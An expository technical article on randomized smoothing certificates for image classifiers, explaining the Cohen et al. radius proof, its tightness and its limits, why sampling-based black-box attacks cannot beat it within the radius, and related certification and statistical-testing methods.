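# Randomized smoothing certificates and black-box attacks that sample perturbations

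## What a smoothing certificate says and what a sampling attack does

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers whose predictions provably withstand small changes to the input. It runs an existing classifier on many copies of the input with random noise added, and returns the most common class. It also returns a certificate, which is a distance within which no change to the input can alter that prediction. The technique defends against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Some attackers search for these inputs in a similar way, by adding random noise to an input and observing which class the classifier returns. This raises the questions of whether a certificate holds against such attacks and what their successes and failures reveal about it.

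### One photograph and its adversarial examples

ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled in 1,000 classes, is a standard test for image classifiers. A classifier receives a 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photograph of a fire engine as a list of 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A good neural network returns "fire engine". An attacker can usually find a change to the numbers, written δ, that no viewer would notice and that makes the same network return "toaster". The changed photograph is called an adversarial example.

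A norm measures the size of a change by reducing the 150,528 differences to one number. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two photographs. The ℓ∞ norm ("ell-infinity") is the largest single difference. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

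The two norms give very different values when a change affects every number at once. Raising all 150,528 values by one brightness level out of 255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5. The ratio between them is the square root of the number of values, here 388. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists the same conversion for certificates, in which an ℓ2 radius certified with Gaussian noise is divided by that square root to give an ℓ∞ radius. An attack result in one norm therefore can't be compared directly with a certificate in the other. Distances below are ℓ2 distances unless the text names the other norm, and *distortion* means the ℓ2 distance between an original input and the adversarial example that an attack found for it.

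Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how a small change to each of the photograph's 150,528 values affects the output. A black-box attacker can only submit a photograph and read the model's output, and each submission is called a query. In the score-based setting, the output is a number for every class, perhaps 0.91 for "fire engine" and 0.06 for "tow truck", so the attacker can tell whether a change is helping before the prediction changes. In the label-only setting, the output is just the predicted class, "fire engine", which stays the same until the attack succeeds.

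### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Call the ordinary network the *base classifier*, *f*. The defender adds to each of the 150,528 values an independent random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the *smoothing noise*. The *smoothed classifier*, *g*, returns whichever class *f* gives most often to such noisy copies of the input *x*:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

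The *top-class probability*, p_A, is the probability that *f* returns this most frequent class. If *f* recognises the fire engine in 99 noisy copies out of 100 on average, p_A is 0.99. Whenever p_A is above one half, *g* keeps its prediction for every change with an ℓ2 norm smaller than the *certified radius*

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian: Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ runs the other way, from a probability to a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, since half the bell lies below its middle, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99 the fire engine gets a radius of 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Had *f* recognised only 90% of the noisy copies, the radius would have been 0.32; at 99.9% it would have been 0.77.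 (Cohen and colleagues also give a slightly larger radius that uses the runner-up class's probability. The version above assumes the worst case, in which the runner-up gets all the remaining votes.)

Within a radius of 0.58, an attacker can shift one colour value by 148 brightness levels, or all of them by about 0.4 of a level each. A typical noisy copy at σ = 0.25 lies at a distance of about 97 from the clean photograph, well over a hundred times the certified radius, and looks like a very grainy photograph. Cohen and colleagues' intuition is that these large random perturbations "drown out" small adversarial ones.

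The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier *g* and doesn't make *f* any more robust. It doesn't guarantee that "fire engine" is the right answer, since a smoothed classifier can give the same wrong answer throughout the certified radius. It also doesn't cover perturbations larger than 0.58, so there may or may not be an adversarial example at 0.6.

Doubling the noise σ to 0.5 would double the radius if p_A stayed the same, but the extra noise makes the fire engine harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. Once p_A drops below about 0.88, the new radius is smaller than the old one. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows this trade-off on ImageNet with one fixed classifier. With σ = 0.5, the classifier is correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 64.4% of photographs, compared with 47.8% with σ = 1.0. At radius 2.0, σ = 1.0 gives 24.0% and σ = 0.5 gives none,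 because the paper's 10,000 noisy copies per photograph are too few to certify that radius with σ = 0.5.

### Where the method came from and how much it certifies

Several groups had tried adding noise and voting as a defence without proving anything about it. According to Cohen and colleagues, the first proof came from Lecuyer and colleagues, who published their method, PixelDP, in 2019. They used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can depend on any one part of its input, and trained the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. Li and colleagues (2018) then obtained a larger radius with tools from information theory. Cohen and colleagues proved the formula above and showed that it is tight, meaning that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the class probabilities under noise alone.

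The usual measure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. Random guessing would score 0.1% even without an attacker. No other certified defence worked on full-resolution ImageNet at the time.

The formula has stayed the same since, and much of the progress has come from base classifiers that classify noisy images more accurately. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of an ordinary classifier to clean up each photograph first. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to denoise and classify in one pass. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues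 (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the separate denoiser and trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. Sun and colleagues chose the smoothing noise separately for each photograph. This raised certified accuracy at radii up to 1.5 over an earlier per-photograph method, though a single well-chosen σ still gave higher certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

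*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) offers an alternative to smoothing that uses no noise. It builds networks whose output provably cannot change faster than their input, so a single run gives a certified radius with no sampling or statistical error. Even when scaled to two billion parameters, this method certifies far fewer photographs at radius 1.0 than randomized smoothing does.

| Work | Approach | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (%) | At radius 1.0 (%) |
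|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | smoothing, training on noisy images | 49 | 37 |
| Lei and colleagues | smoothing, one network denoises and classifies | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | smoothing, classifier trained on denoising errors | 74 | 64 |
| Sun and colleagues | smoothing, noise chosen per photograph | 60.6 | 48.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | no noise, deterministic | not given | 22.4 |

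Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 photographs, so chance alone could move their 74% by nearly nine points either way; Lei and colleagues used 500. All three recent smoothing papers reran Carlini and colleagues' method as a baseline, and its results at radius 0.5 ranged from 61% to 68%, depending on the classifier behind the denoiser and on whether it had extra training. Gaps of a few points between papers therefore mean little, but the rise from about half to between three fifths and three quarters is real.

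### Attacks that sample

Someone with white-box access to the network would normally attack the fire engine by following gradients. The attacker computes the direction in which a small step most reduces the network's confidence in "fire engine", takes the step, moves the result back within the permitted distance if necessary, and repeats. A *sampling attack* uses no gradients. The attacker draws candidate inputs from a probability distribution around the photograph, the *attack distribution*, submits each one as a query, and keeps those that the model misclassifies. The simplest attack distribution is Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation per value, the *search noise* *s*. In more elaborate attacks, the attacker uses the replies to adjust the distribution. If candidates with a darker windscreen score lower on "fire engine", the next batch will tend to have darker windscreens. Sampling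 needs many queries to estimate a direction, whereas gradient search gets one for all 150,528 values from a single calculation. But sampling also works on a model behind a web interface, or on one whose gradients are useless.

Defender and attacker thus perform the same operation, adding Gaussian noise to a photograph and asking for its class, so their results are easy to confuse. If the attacker can query *f* directly and uses the defender's own distribution, with *s* = σ = 0.25, about one candidate in 100 will come back with the wrong class, since p_A is 0.99. Each such candidate is a successful attack on *f*, at a distortion of about 97. The certificate still holds, because its radius of 0.58 was calculated with that one copy in 100 already counted as misclassified. To contradict the certificate, the attacker would need a photograph within 0.58 of the original for which *g*, the winner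 of the whole vote, is a different class. Sampling candidates that close requires a search noise of about 0.0015, less than half a brightness level.

### The question in three parts

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) states that the guarantee holds for any perturbation within the radius, "no matter its source", which would include perturbations sampled by an attack. The theorem mentions only the size of δ, which supports that reading. But an attack can adapt its sampling distribution to thousands of replies from the model under attack, and the proof must be checked to determine whether this adaptation affects the guarantee.

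Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so a deployed system approximates *g* with a *sampled classifier*, which votes over a finite number *n* of noisy copies of the input and can answer differently from one call to the next. The theorem applies to *g*, but attackers face the sampled classifier. For the certificate, the system replaces p_A with a lower confidence bound, which leaves a small *failure probability* α, often 0.001, that one run of the procedure gives a wrong result.

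Some newer systems depart further from the theorem to save time. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict p_A in one pass and correct its predictions on a calibration set. Their correction assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images, which may not hold for an attacker's input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates the effect of noise with a formula and reports 58.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 for a network trained without noise. In the same comparison, ordinary smoothing of a network trained without noise classifies 0.4% of photographs correctly at radius zero. The 58.2% therefore seems to describe the approximation rather than *g* as defined above.

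*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) contains a typical test of a certificate against an attack. It evaluates a smoothed detector of malicious network traffic on adversarial examples made on a substitute model. Accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The attack budget was in ℓ∞ and the certificate in ℓ2 at the same numerical value, which if anything gave the attacker more room. The paper calls the experiment "a consistency check, not a replacement for the formal guarantee". That caution is justified, because a gap of 30 points may mean that the certificates were conservative, as the paper concludes from its use of only 200 noisy copies, or that the attack was weak, and the accuracy figures alone don't show which.

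A successful attack is just as easy to misread. An adversarial example outside the radius is compatible with the certificate. One inside the radius would be an important finding, but if the theorem is sound, the cause must be an estimate of p_A that was too high by chance, a vote over too few noisy copies, floating-point error, or an attacker who queried *f* instead of the smoothed classifier.

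## Why the guarantee does not depend on how the perturbation was found

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as a claim about every input within a given distance. For a smoothed classifier, that claim needs a proof. The proof assumes nothing about how the attacker chose the perturbation δ, including whether they saw the model's replies first, so no attack within that distance can escape the guarantee.

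### The worst classifier with the same votes

Cohen and colleagues sketch the proof for two classes, here "fire engine" and everything else. The two-class proof is enough for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, because a class with more than half the votes wins no matter how the other classes split the rest.

For any change δ, there are two clouds of noisy copies with the same spread σ, one centred on the original photograph *x* and one on the changed photograph *x* + δ. The defender knows only that *f* returns "fire engine" on a share p_A of the original cloud. *g* keeps its prediction if *f* also returns "fire engine" on more than half of the shifted cloud. Since *f* could be any function with that share p_A, the proof considers the worst case, which is the function that returns "fire engine" on the smallest share of the shifted cloud.

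At a point *z*, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original cloud is

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{shifted}}(z)}{\mu_{\text{original}}(z)}=\exp\left(\frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The ratio depends on *z* only through δᵀ(*z* − *x*), which measures how far *z* lies from *x* in the direction of δ. So the ratio increases as *z* moves in that direction and stays the same as *z* moves perpendicular to it.

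*f* can be wrong on at most a share 1 − p_A of the original cloud. In the worst case, these mistakes fall where the ratio is highest, because that is where they make up the largest share of the shifted cloud. The worst *f* is therefore a linear classifier that returns "fire engine" up to a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and a wrong class everywhere beyond it. No other arrangement does more damage, because moving mistakes from beyond the boundary to in front of it keeps their share of the original cloud the same but puts them where the ratio is lower. This argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful way to tell two distributions apart.

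It remains to find the boundary. Along any single direction the original cloud is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so a boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from *x* leaves exactly a share p_A on the correct side. The centre of the shifted cloud is closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖. The worst classifier's share of correct votes there is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

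and this exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius R.

For the fire engine, with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the guaranteed share of votes falls from 99% at the original photograph to 94% at a distance of 0.2, 77% at 0.4, 63% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.58. At a distance of 0.5, the noisy copies beyond the boundary are at least 14 times as dense in the shifted cloud as in the original one. This is how the error rate could grow from 1% to 37%, the maximum possible at that distance.

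Each step of the proof holds for any fixed δ and any function *f*, even a randomized one. An attacker might find δ by drawing it from a Gaussian, by using 10,000 queries to adapt a sampling distribution, or by reading the network's weights. In every case the attack ends with a particular δ, and the inequality applies to it.

### The same result as a speed limit

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, reach the same radius by a shorter route. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that *f* returns "fire engine" on noisy copies of *x*. Then for any two inputs,

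$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(p(x'))-\Phi^{-1}(p(x))\right|\le\frac{\|x'-x\|}{\sigma}.$$

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most 1/σ times the distance the input moves. The proof bounds how steeply *p* can change at a point where its value is known, and the steepest case is again a half-space.

With σ = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(*p*) can fall by at most 4 for each unit of distance. It starts at 2.33, and the prediction cannot change while it stays above zero, so a perturbation that changes the prediction must have a length of at least 2.33 / 4 = 0.58. Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler limit on the slope of *p* itself, but that would certify only 0.15 for the same photograph. The simpler limit could never certify more than about 0.63σ, however close p_A came to 1.

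The Lipschitz form holds between any two points, which is useful when an attack moves in many small steps. An attacker who has moved a distance of 0.4 from the fire engine image must still move at least 0.18 to change the prediction. The guarantee depends only on the straight-line distance from the original image, so a long search with many turns does not weaken it.

The guarantee also helps a defender who never sees the original. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that a deployed system receives a photograph that someone may already have altered, and computes its certificate for that photograph. Distance is the same in both directions, so if the received photograph has a radius of 0.58 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the original lies inside the ball and gets the same prediction. Some changes aren't symmetric.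 If an attacker can insert words into a text, the defender has to certify against deletions.

### What can happen beyond the radius

The radius is also tight, by the same argument. For every δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same class probabilities at *x* but makes *g* change its prediction at *x* + δ. Cohen and colleagues prove this with the worst-case classifier described above, whose flat boundary is now closer to *x* than the changed photograph is. A larger radius therefore requires a higher p_A or extra knowledge about *f*.

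A given classifier may still have no adversarial example just outside its radius, because the worst-case classifier depends on the direction of δ, and no single *f* can be the worst case in every direction. But for a linear *f* with two classes, *g* is identical to *f* and R is exactly the distance to the decision boundary, so moving just beyond R in one direction does change the class.

At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose certified radius is far too small. Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and *f* returns class 2 between −0.613 and 0.613 and class 1 everywhere else. When noise is added to an input of zero, *f* returns class 1 with probability 0.54, which gives a radius of 0.1. Moving the input in either direction makes class 2 less likely, so *g* returns class 1 everywhere and no attack can succeed. The same construction works for any positive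 radius, however small. How close neural networks come to the linear case has to be measured by experiment.

### What follows for sampling attacks

Suppose the attacker draws δ from any attack distribution Q. A candidate can change the prediction of *g* only if its length is at least R, so

$$\Pr_{\delta\sim Q}\big[g(x+\delta)\ne g(x)\big]\le\Pr_{\delta\sim Q}\big[\|\delta\|\ge R\big].$$

If the attacker's sampling distribution Q lies entirely inside the certified ball, the success rate is zero. This holds for any number of queries, even if the attacker adjusts Q after every reply, provided each new distribution also lies inside the ball. If an attack sometimes samples outside the ball, the probability that it succeeds at least once in a run is at most the probability that at least one candidate falls outside.

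The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. If an attack must keep its perturbation of each photograph smaller than *r*, the accuracy of *g* under attack can't drop below its certified accuracy at *r*, however the attack finds the perturbations.

In high dimensions, nearly all samples of Gaussian search noise have almost the same length, so the bound is close to all-or-nothing. With 150,528 colour values, that length is about 388 times the search noise *s*. The bound for the fire engine's radius of 0.58 is as follows.

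| Search noise *s* | Typical length of a candidate | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0014 | 0.54 | practically 0 |
| 0.0015 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 0.0016 | 0.62 | practically 1 |

When the bound is near 1, the theorem no longer rules out a successful attack, but the attack may still fail. Random noise much longer than R often fails, because most of its length lies in directions that do little to change the prediction.

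Learning where to sample can help an attack only outside the ball, where it can concentrate its candidates on the few directions that lead to a different class. The replies can reveal the direction in which the vote for "fire engine" drops fastest, but even in that direction the class changes only at a distance of R or more.

### The conditions

To violate the certificate, an attacker has to change the prediction of the smoothed classifier *g*. The base classifier *f* can be wrong at points inside the ball, even at the clean photograph, without violating it. A single point has zero probability under Gaussian noise, so the label *f* gives it has no effect on p_A.

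The attack budget also has to be measured in ℓ2. A common ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 lets an attacker move the photograph by up to 12.2 in ℓ2, which is 21 times the radius certified for the fire engine.

The guarantee applies only to the ideal *g*, computed without rounding errors. Near the edge of the ball, the guaranteed vote is only just above one half, and at a distance of 0.57 it is 52%. A classifier that votes over 100 noisy copies could therefore easily get a majority for another class. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is close to prevent such errors, but an attacker can use perturbations just inside the radius to force frequent abstentions.

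The sampled classifier must also draw fresh noise for each query. Zargarbashi and colleagues allow their attacker to know the architecture, the weights and the clean input, but not the random numbers the system will draw for the next query. If the system reused the same noise offsets every time, an attacker could look for a δ that fails for those offsets, and the proof for *g* wouldn't cover a vote taken over fixed offsets.

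### Other noise and other norms

The proof uses the Gaussian only to find where the density ratio is high. Several groups have since replaced that step with something more general. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), Dvijotham and colleagues turned certification into a convex optimisation problem in 2020, using measures of how much the two noise distributions differ.

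Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, start from the same question as Cohen and colleagues. Out of all functions with values between 0 and 1 that average p_A on the original cloud, which has the lowest average on the shifted one? They let the defender choose any noise density π₀ and any set B of allowed changes. Writing π_δ for the noise density shifted by δ, they show that the average on the shifted cloud is at least

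$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda p_A-\max_{\delta\in B}\int\big(\lambda\pi_0(z)-\pi_\delta(z)\big)_+\,dz\right\},$$

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The number λ is the density ratio at the boundary. The worst function is right wherever the ratio is below λ and wrong wherever it is above. If the whole expression is greater than one half, *g* keeps its prediction for every δ in B, so the guarantee is still independent of the attack.

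With Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 ball, the expression reduces to Cohen and colleagues' formula. With Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, it gives a radius of −*b* ln(2(1 − p_A)) in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute differences), where *b* is the scale of the noise. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and p_A = 0.99 would give the fire engine an ℓ1 radius of 0.69, while the Gaussian certificate guarantees only 0.58 in that norm.

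Zhang and colleagues also designed new kinds of noise that put more probability close to the original photograph, so the copies *f* receives are less distorted. These have no closed formula, but the worst δ always lies at a known point on the edge of the allowed set, and sampling can estimate the integral there. On ImageNet, the new noise raised certified accuracy in the ℓ1 norm by one to four percentage points over Laplace noise.

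Certification is harder in the ℓ∞ norm. For Gaussian noise, Zhang and colleagues prove that certifying all changes of up to *r* per colour value is exactly as hard as certifying an ℓ2 ball of radius √*d* · *r*, where *d* is the number of values. This is because the corners of the allowed cube, where every value changes by the full *r*, lie at that distance from its centre. Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √*d*, here 388, gives the best ℓ∞ certificate that p_A allows under Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues instead propose noise shaped to the cube, with more probability towards its corners.

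### Noise confined to a feasible set

Some systems discard some of the noisy copies before the vote, for example copies that break a physical constraint or that *f* classifies with low confidence. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the usual formula. Suppose a system discards nine copies in ten, and one class gets 90% of the votes among the rest. Then only 9% of all noisy copies were kept and given that class. The Neyman–Pearson argument applies to the 9%, not the 90%, because the 90% is calculated by dividing by the share of copies kept, which can also change when the attacker moves the input.

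Their simplest counterexample has a single number as input and σ = 1. The system discards noisy copies between −1 and 1, then assigns class 0 to those below −1 and class 1 to those above 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 wins 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the vote is symmetric around zero, so the prediction flips at zero, 0.1 away from the input.

The formula's validity depends on the shape of the set of copies that the system keeps. Khilji and colleagues prove that it remains valid for every fixed convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of photographs with all values between 0 and 1 is convex, so the formula still holds when the noise is restricted to valid pixel values. It also holds when each noisy copy is clipped to that range, because the clipping can count as part of *f*. For other sets,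 the vote shares alone do not guarantee any positive radius. Counting discarded copies in the denominator is a safe alternative, and gives exactly 0.1 in the counterexample.

Khilji and colleagues found this error in the released image code of AuditVotes, a 2026 smoothing defence that keeps only copies classified with more than 90% confidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the released code counted 60.1% of test images as correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5. The valid calculation certified 32.0%, and ordinary smoothing without the filter certified 39.2%.

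They then attacked 128 images and confirmed 12 cases in which the prediction changed inside the reported radius, at 86% to 99% of that radius. They verified each change with fresh samples, which rules out an unlucky estimate or a noisy vote as the explanation. These cases don't contradict Cohen and colleagues' theorem, because the software applied the theorem's formula to a procedure that the theorem doesn't cover.

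A better certificate can recover some of the loss when the filter has a suitable shape. Khilji and colleagues built one such filter and tested it on 2,000 newer images of the same ten classes. At radius 0.2, their certificate covered 892 correctly classified images, compared with 725 when discarded copies were counted in the denominator. Smoothing without a filter covered 948, so the filter did not improve certified accuracy in these experiments.

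### Certificates without a failure probability

Other certificates also hold for every δ but don't use noise. Cohen and colleagues divide them into exact and conservative methods. An exact method either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or produces one. Brau and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, so no efficient general algorithm is known. In 2019, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 units.

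Conservative methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify a prediction that is robust. The simplest uses interval bounds. If an attacker may change each colour value by up to one brightness level, every value lies in a known range. The method uses these ranges to compute the range that each unit in the first layer can reach, then repeats this for each later layer up to the output. If the lowest possible score for "fire engine" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

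The ranges widen quickly because the method does not account for how units depend on one another. Suppose two units have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2.

Convex relaxations keep track of some of these dependencies. They replace the bent graph of each ReLU unit with a slightly larger convex region, and an optimiser searches for the worst case within it. Since the region contains everything the network can do, a proof for the region also holds for the network. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with one such method, by Wong and colleagues (2018), on CIFAR-10, using the same small architecture for both. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute the gap to the relaxation method's training, which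 constrains the network so strongly that many of its weights become zero.

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the scores are L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2. A network with L = 1 and scores of 2.1 for "fire engine" and 1.3 for "tow truck" has a radius of 0.8 / 1.41, or 0.57, which takes a single run to compute. For an ordinary network, the easy way to bound L is to multiply the bounds of all its layers, but the result is so large that the radius is useless. The network therefore has to be designed to have a small L. That excludes standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, because no finite L holds for them. Smoothing allows these layers because it uses only the outputs of *f*.

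Smoothing still has higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz networks at small radii, but the gap is smaller than at radius 1.0. Hu and colleagues reach 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14 with their two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network. Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56.1% for ordinary smoothing at the same radius, with a different network and 2,000 runs per photograph instead of one.

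Zargarbashi and colleagues try to avoid that computation by replacing the certification step with a test that needs only one run. They use a set of unlabelled images to limit how often the test wrongly approves a prediction. Their guarantee still covers every δ within the radius, but it holds only on average over photographs. With a tolerated error rate of 5%, the test approved 56% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.14, compared with 70% for full smoothing. An attacker who can choose which photograph to alter could target the ones the test gets wrong.

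With a deterministic certificate, the attacker queries the same network that the proof covers, and there is no sampling error. A single adversarial example inside the certified radius would therefore mean that the proof or the software contains a mistake.

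## Guarantees about random perturbations instead of worst-case ones

A certificate that covers every perturbation within a radius requires either running the network thousands of times per photograph or restricting its design. It is much easier to measure how often a classifier fails on perturbations drawn at random from a stated distribution. This can give a rigorous guarantee, but only for that distribution, and an attacker can use a different one.

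### Counting failures in random draws

Suppose a tester draws N perturbations of the fire engine photograph independently from an attack distribution Q, and the classifier returns "fire engine" every time. If the true failure rate under Q were *q*, a run without failures would have probability (1 − *q*)^N. Setting this equal to the failure probability α and solving for *q* gives an upper bound that holds with confidence 1 − α:

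$$q\le 1-\alpha^{1/N}.$$

For N = 3,000 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.1%. At this confidence level it is always close to 3/N, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million draws without a failure. Neither the number of pixels nor the size of the network affects the calculation.

A classifier can pass a test on random perturbations and still be easy to attack. Take a linear classifier whose decision boundary lies at a distance of 1.0 from a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 crosses the boundary only if its component towards the boundary exceeds four standard deviations, which happens about three times in 100,000 draws. A tester who draws 3,000 perturbations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Those perturbations have a typical length of 13.9, but an attacker who knows the right direction succeeds every time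 with a length of just over 1.0. Moving the centre of the same noise by 1.0 in that direction raises the failure rate to 50%.

A randomized smoothing certificate starts from the share of noisy copies of an input that the classifier *f* gets right. It then uses a Neyman–Pearson argument to limit how far the failure rate can rise when an attacker moves the centre of the noise. A binomial bound computed from the same kind of count covers only the distribution that was sampled. If an attacker changes the distribution after seeing the model's replies, the earlier draws no longer bound the failure rate under the new one.

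### Isotropic noise against the smoothed classifier

If the defender knows the attack distribution, they can bound the attack's success against *g* beyond the certified radius. The following worked example, which is not a published result, uses isotropic noise (the same spread in every direction) on a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99. The attacker adds Gaussian search noise with *s* = 0.025. The candidate perturbations have a typical length of 0.025 × √3,072 ≈ 1.39, while the certified radius is 0.58, so the worst-case theorem rules out almost none of them.

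To find *g*'s vote at a candidate, the defender adds smoothing noise on top of the search noise. Averaged over all candidates, *f* therefore receives the original image plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² + *s*², only 1% more than σ². How much can this extra 1% lower the average share of correct votes?

At any point, the density of the wider noise divided by that of the original noise depends only on the distance from the image, and it increases with that distance. The worst *f* therefore makes all its mistakes outside a ball around the image that holds 99% of the original noisy copies. The squared length of Gaussian noise, divided by its variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with 3,072 degrees of freedom, whose 99% point is about 3,257. The average share of wrong votes is thus at most

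$$\Pr\left[\chi^2_{3072}>\frac{3257}{1+s^2/\sigma^2}\right],$$

which is 2.7% for *s* = 0.025. The average top-class probability stays above 0.97.

A candidate can change the prediction of *g* only if at least half its votes are wrong. If the average share of wrong votes is 2.7%, then by Markov's inequality at most 5.4% of the candidates (2.7/50) can have that many wrong votes.

| Search noise *s* | Typical length of a candidate | Largest possible average share of wrong votes | Bound on candidates that change *g* |
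|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.39 | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| 0.04 | 2.2 | 9.3% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 22% | 44% |
| 0.06 | 3.3 | 46% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | practically 100% | none |

Markov's inequality gives a loose bound, and the true limit at *s* = 0.025 is far below 5%. Salman and colleagues proved a Lipschitz form of the theorem, in which Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Under Gaussian search noise, the tails of this value around its median are therefore no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation *s*/σ, which is 0.1 here. At most half the candidates can have more than twice the average share of wrong votes, so the median vote share is at least 94.6%. The median of Φ⁻¹ is then at least 1.61, which is sixteen standard deviations above zero, the point where the prediction could change, so the chance that one candidate succeeds is below 10⁻⁵⁰.

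At *s* = 0.25 both versions of the bound fail, and no better bound is possible from p_A alone. A classifier *f* that is right within a distance of 14.27 from the image and wrong everywhere beyond it has p_A = 0.99. The noisy copies of a candidate lie about 19.6 from the image, so practically every candidate changes the prediction of *g*. If *f* were linear with the same p_A, only 1% of the candidates would change it.

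But the linear classifier is easier to attack deliberately. A perturbation of 0.58 in the right direction changes its prediction, while changing the ball-shaped classifier's prediction takes a perturbation of about 3.4, whatever the direction. So one classifier can be more resistant than another to random noise but less resistant to a chosen perturbation.

### Estimating very rare failures

Counting failures among random samples is too slow when failures are rare. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate small failure rates with multi-level splitting, a technique from 1951. The tester chooses a distribution of inputs and a score that rises as the network gets closer to failing. For an image classifier, the score is the network's highest output for any wrong class minus its output for the original class, and the network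 fails when the score is zero or more.

The method estimates the probability of a rare failure by multiplying the probabilities of a series of more common events. For example, it might start with 10,000 random inputs and keep the 10% with the highest scores. The lowest score kept becomes the threshold. The method copies the kept inputs until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the threshold. This spreads the copies over the region above the threshold, and the next round keeps the top 10% of them. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1, so a failure region first reached after 12 rounds has a probability of around one in a trillion. If the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, the method stops and returns zero.

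Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already settled 500 properties of the network and found inputs that violated 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each, and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the 172. For those eight, the binomial bound would have put the failure rate below three in ten billion, which may well have been correct even though inputs that violated the property existed.

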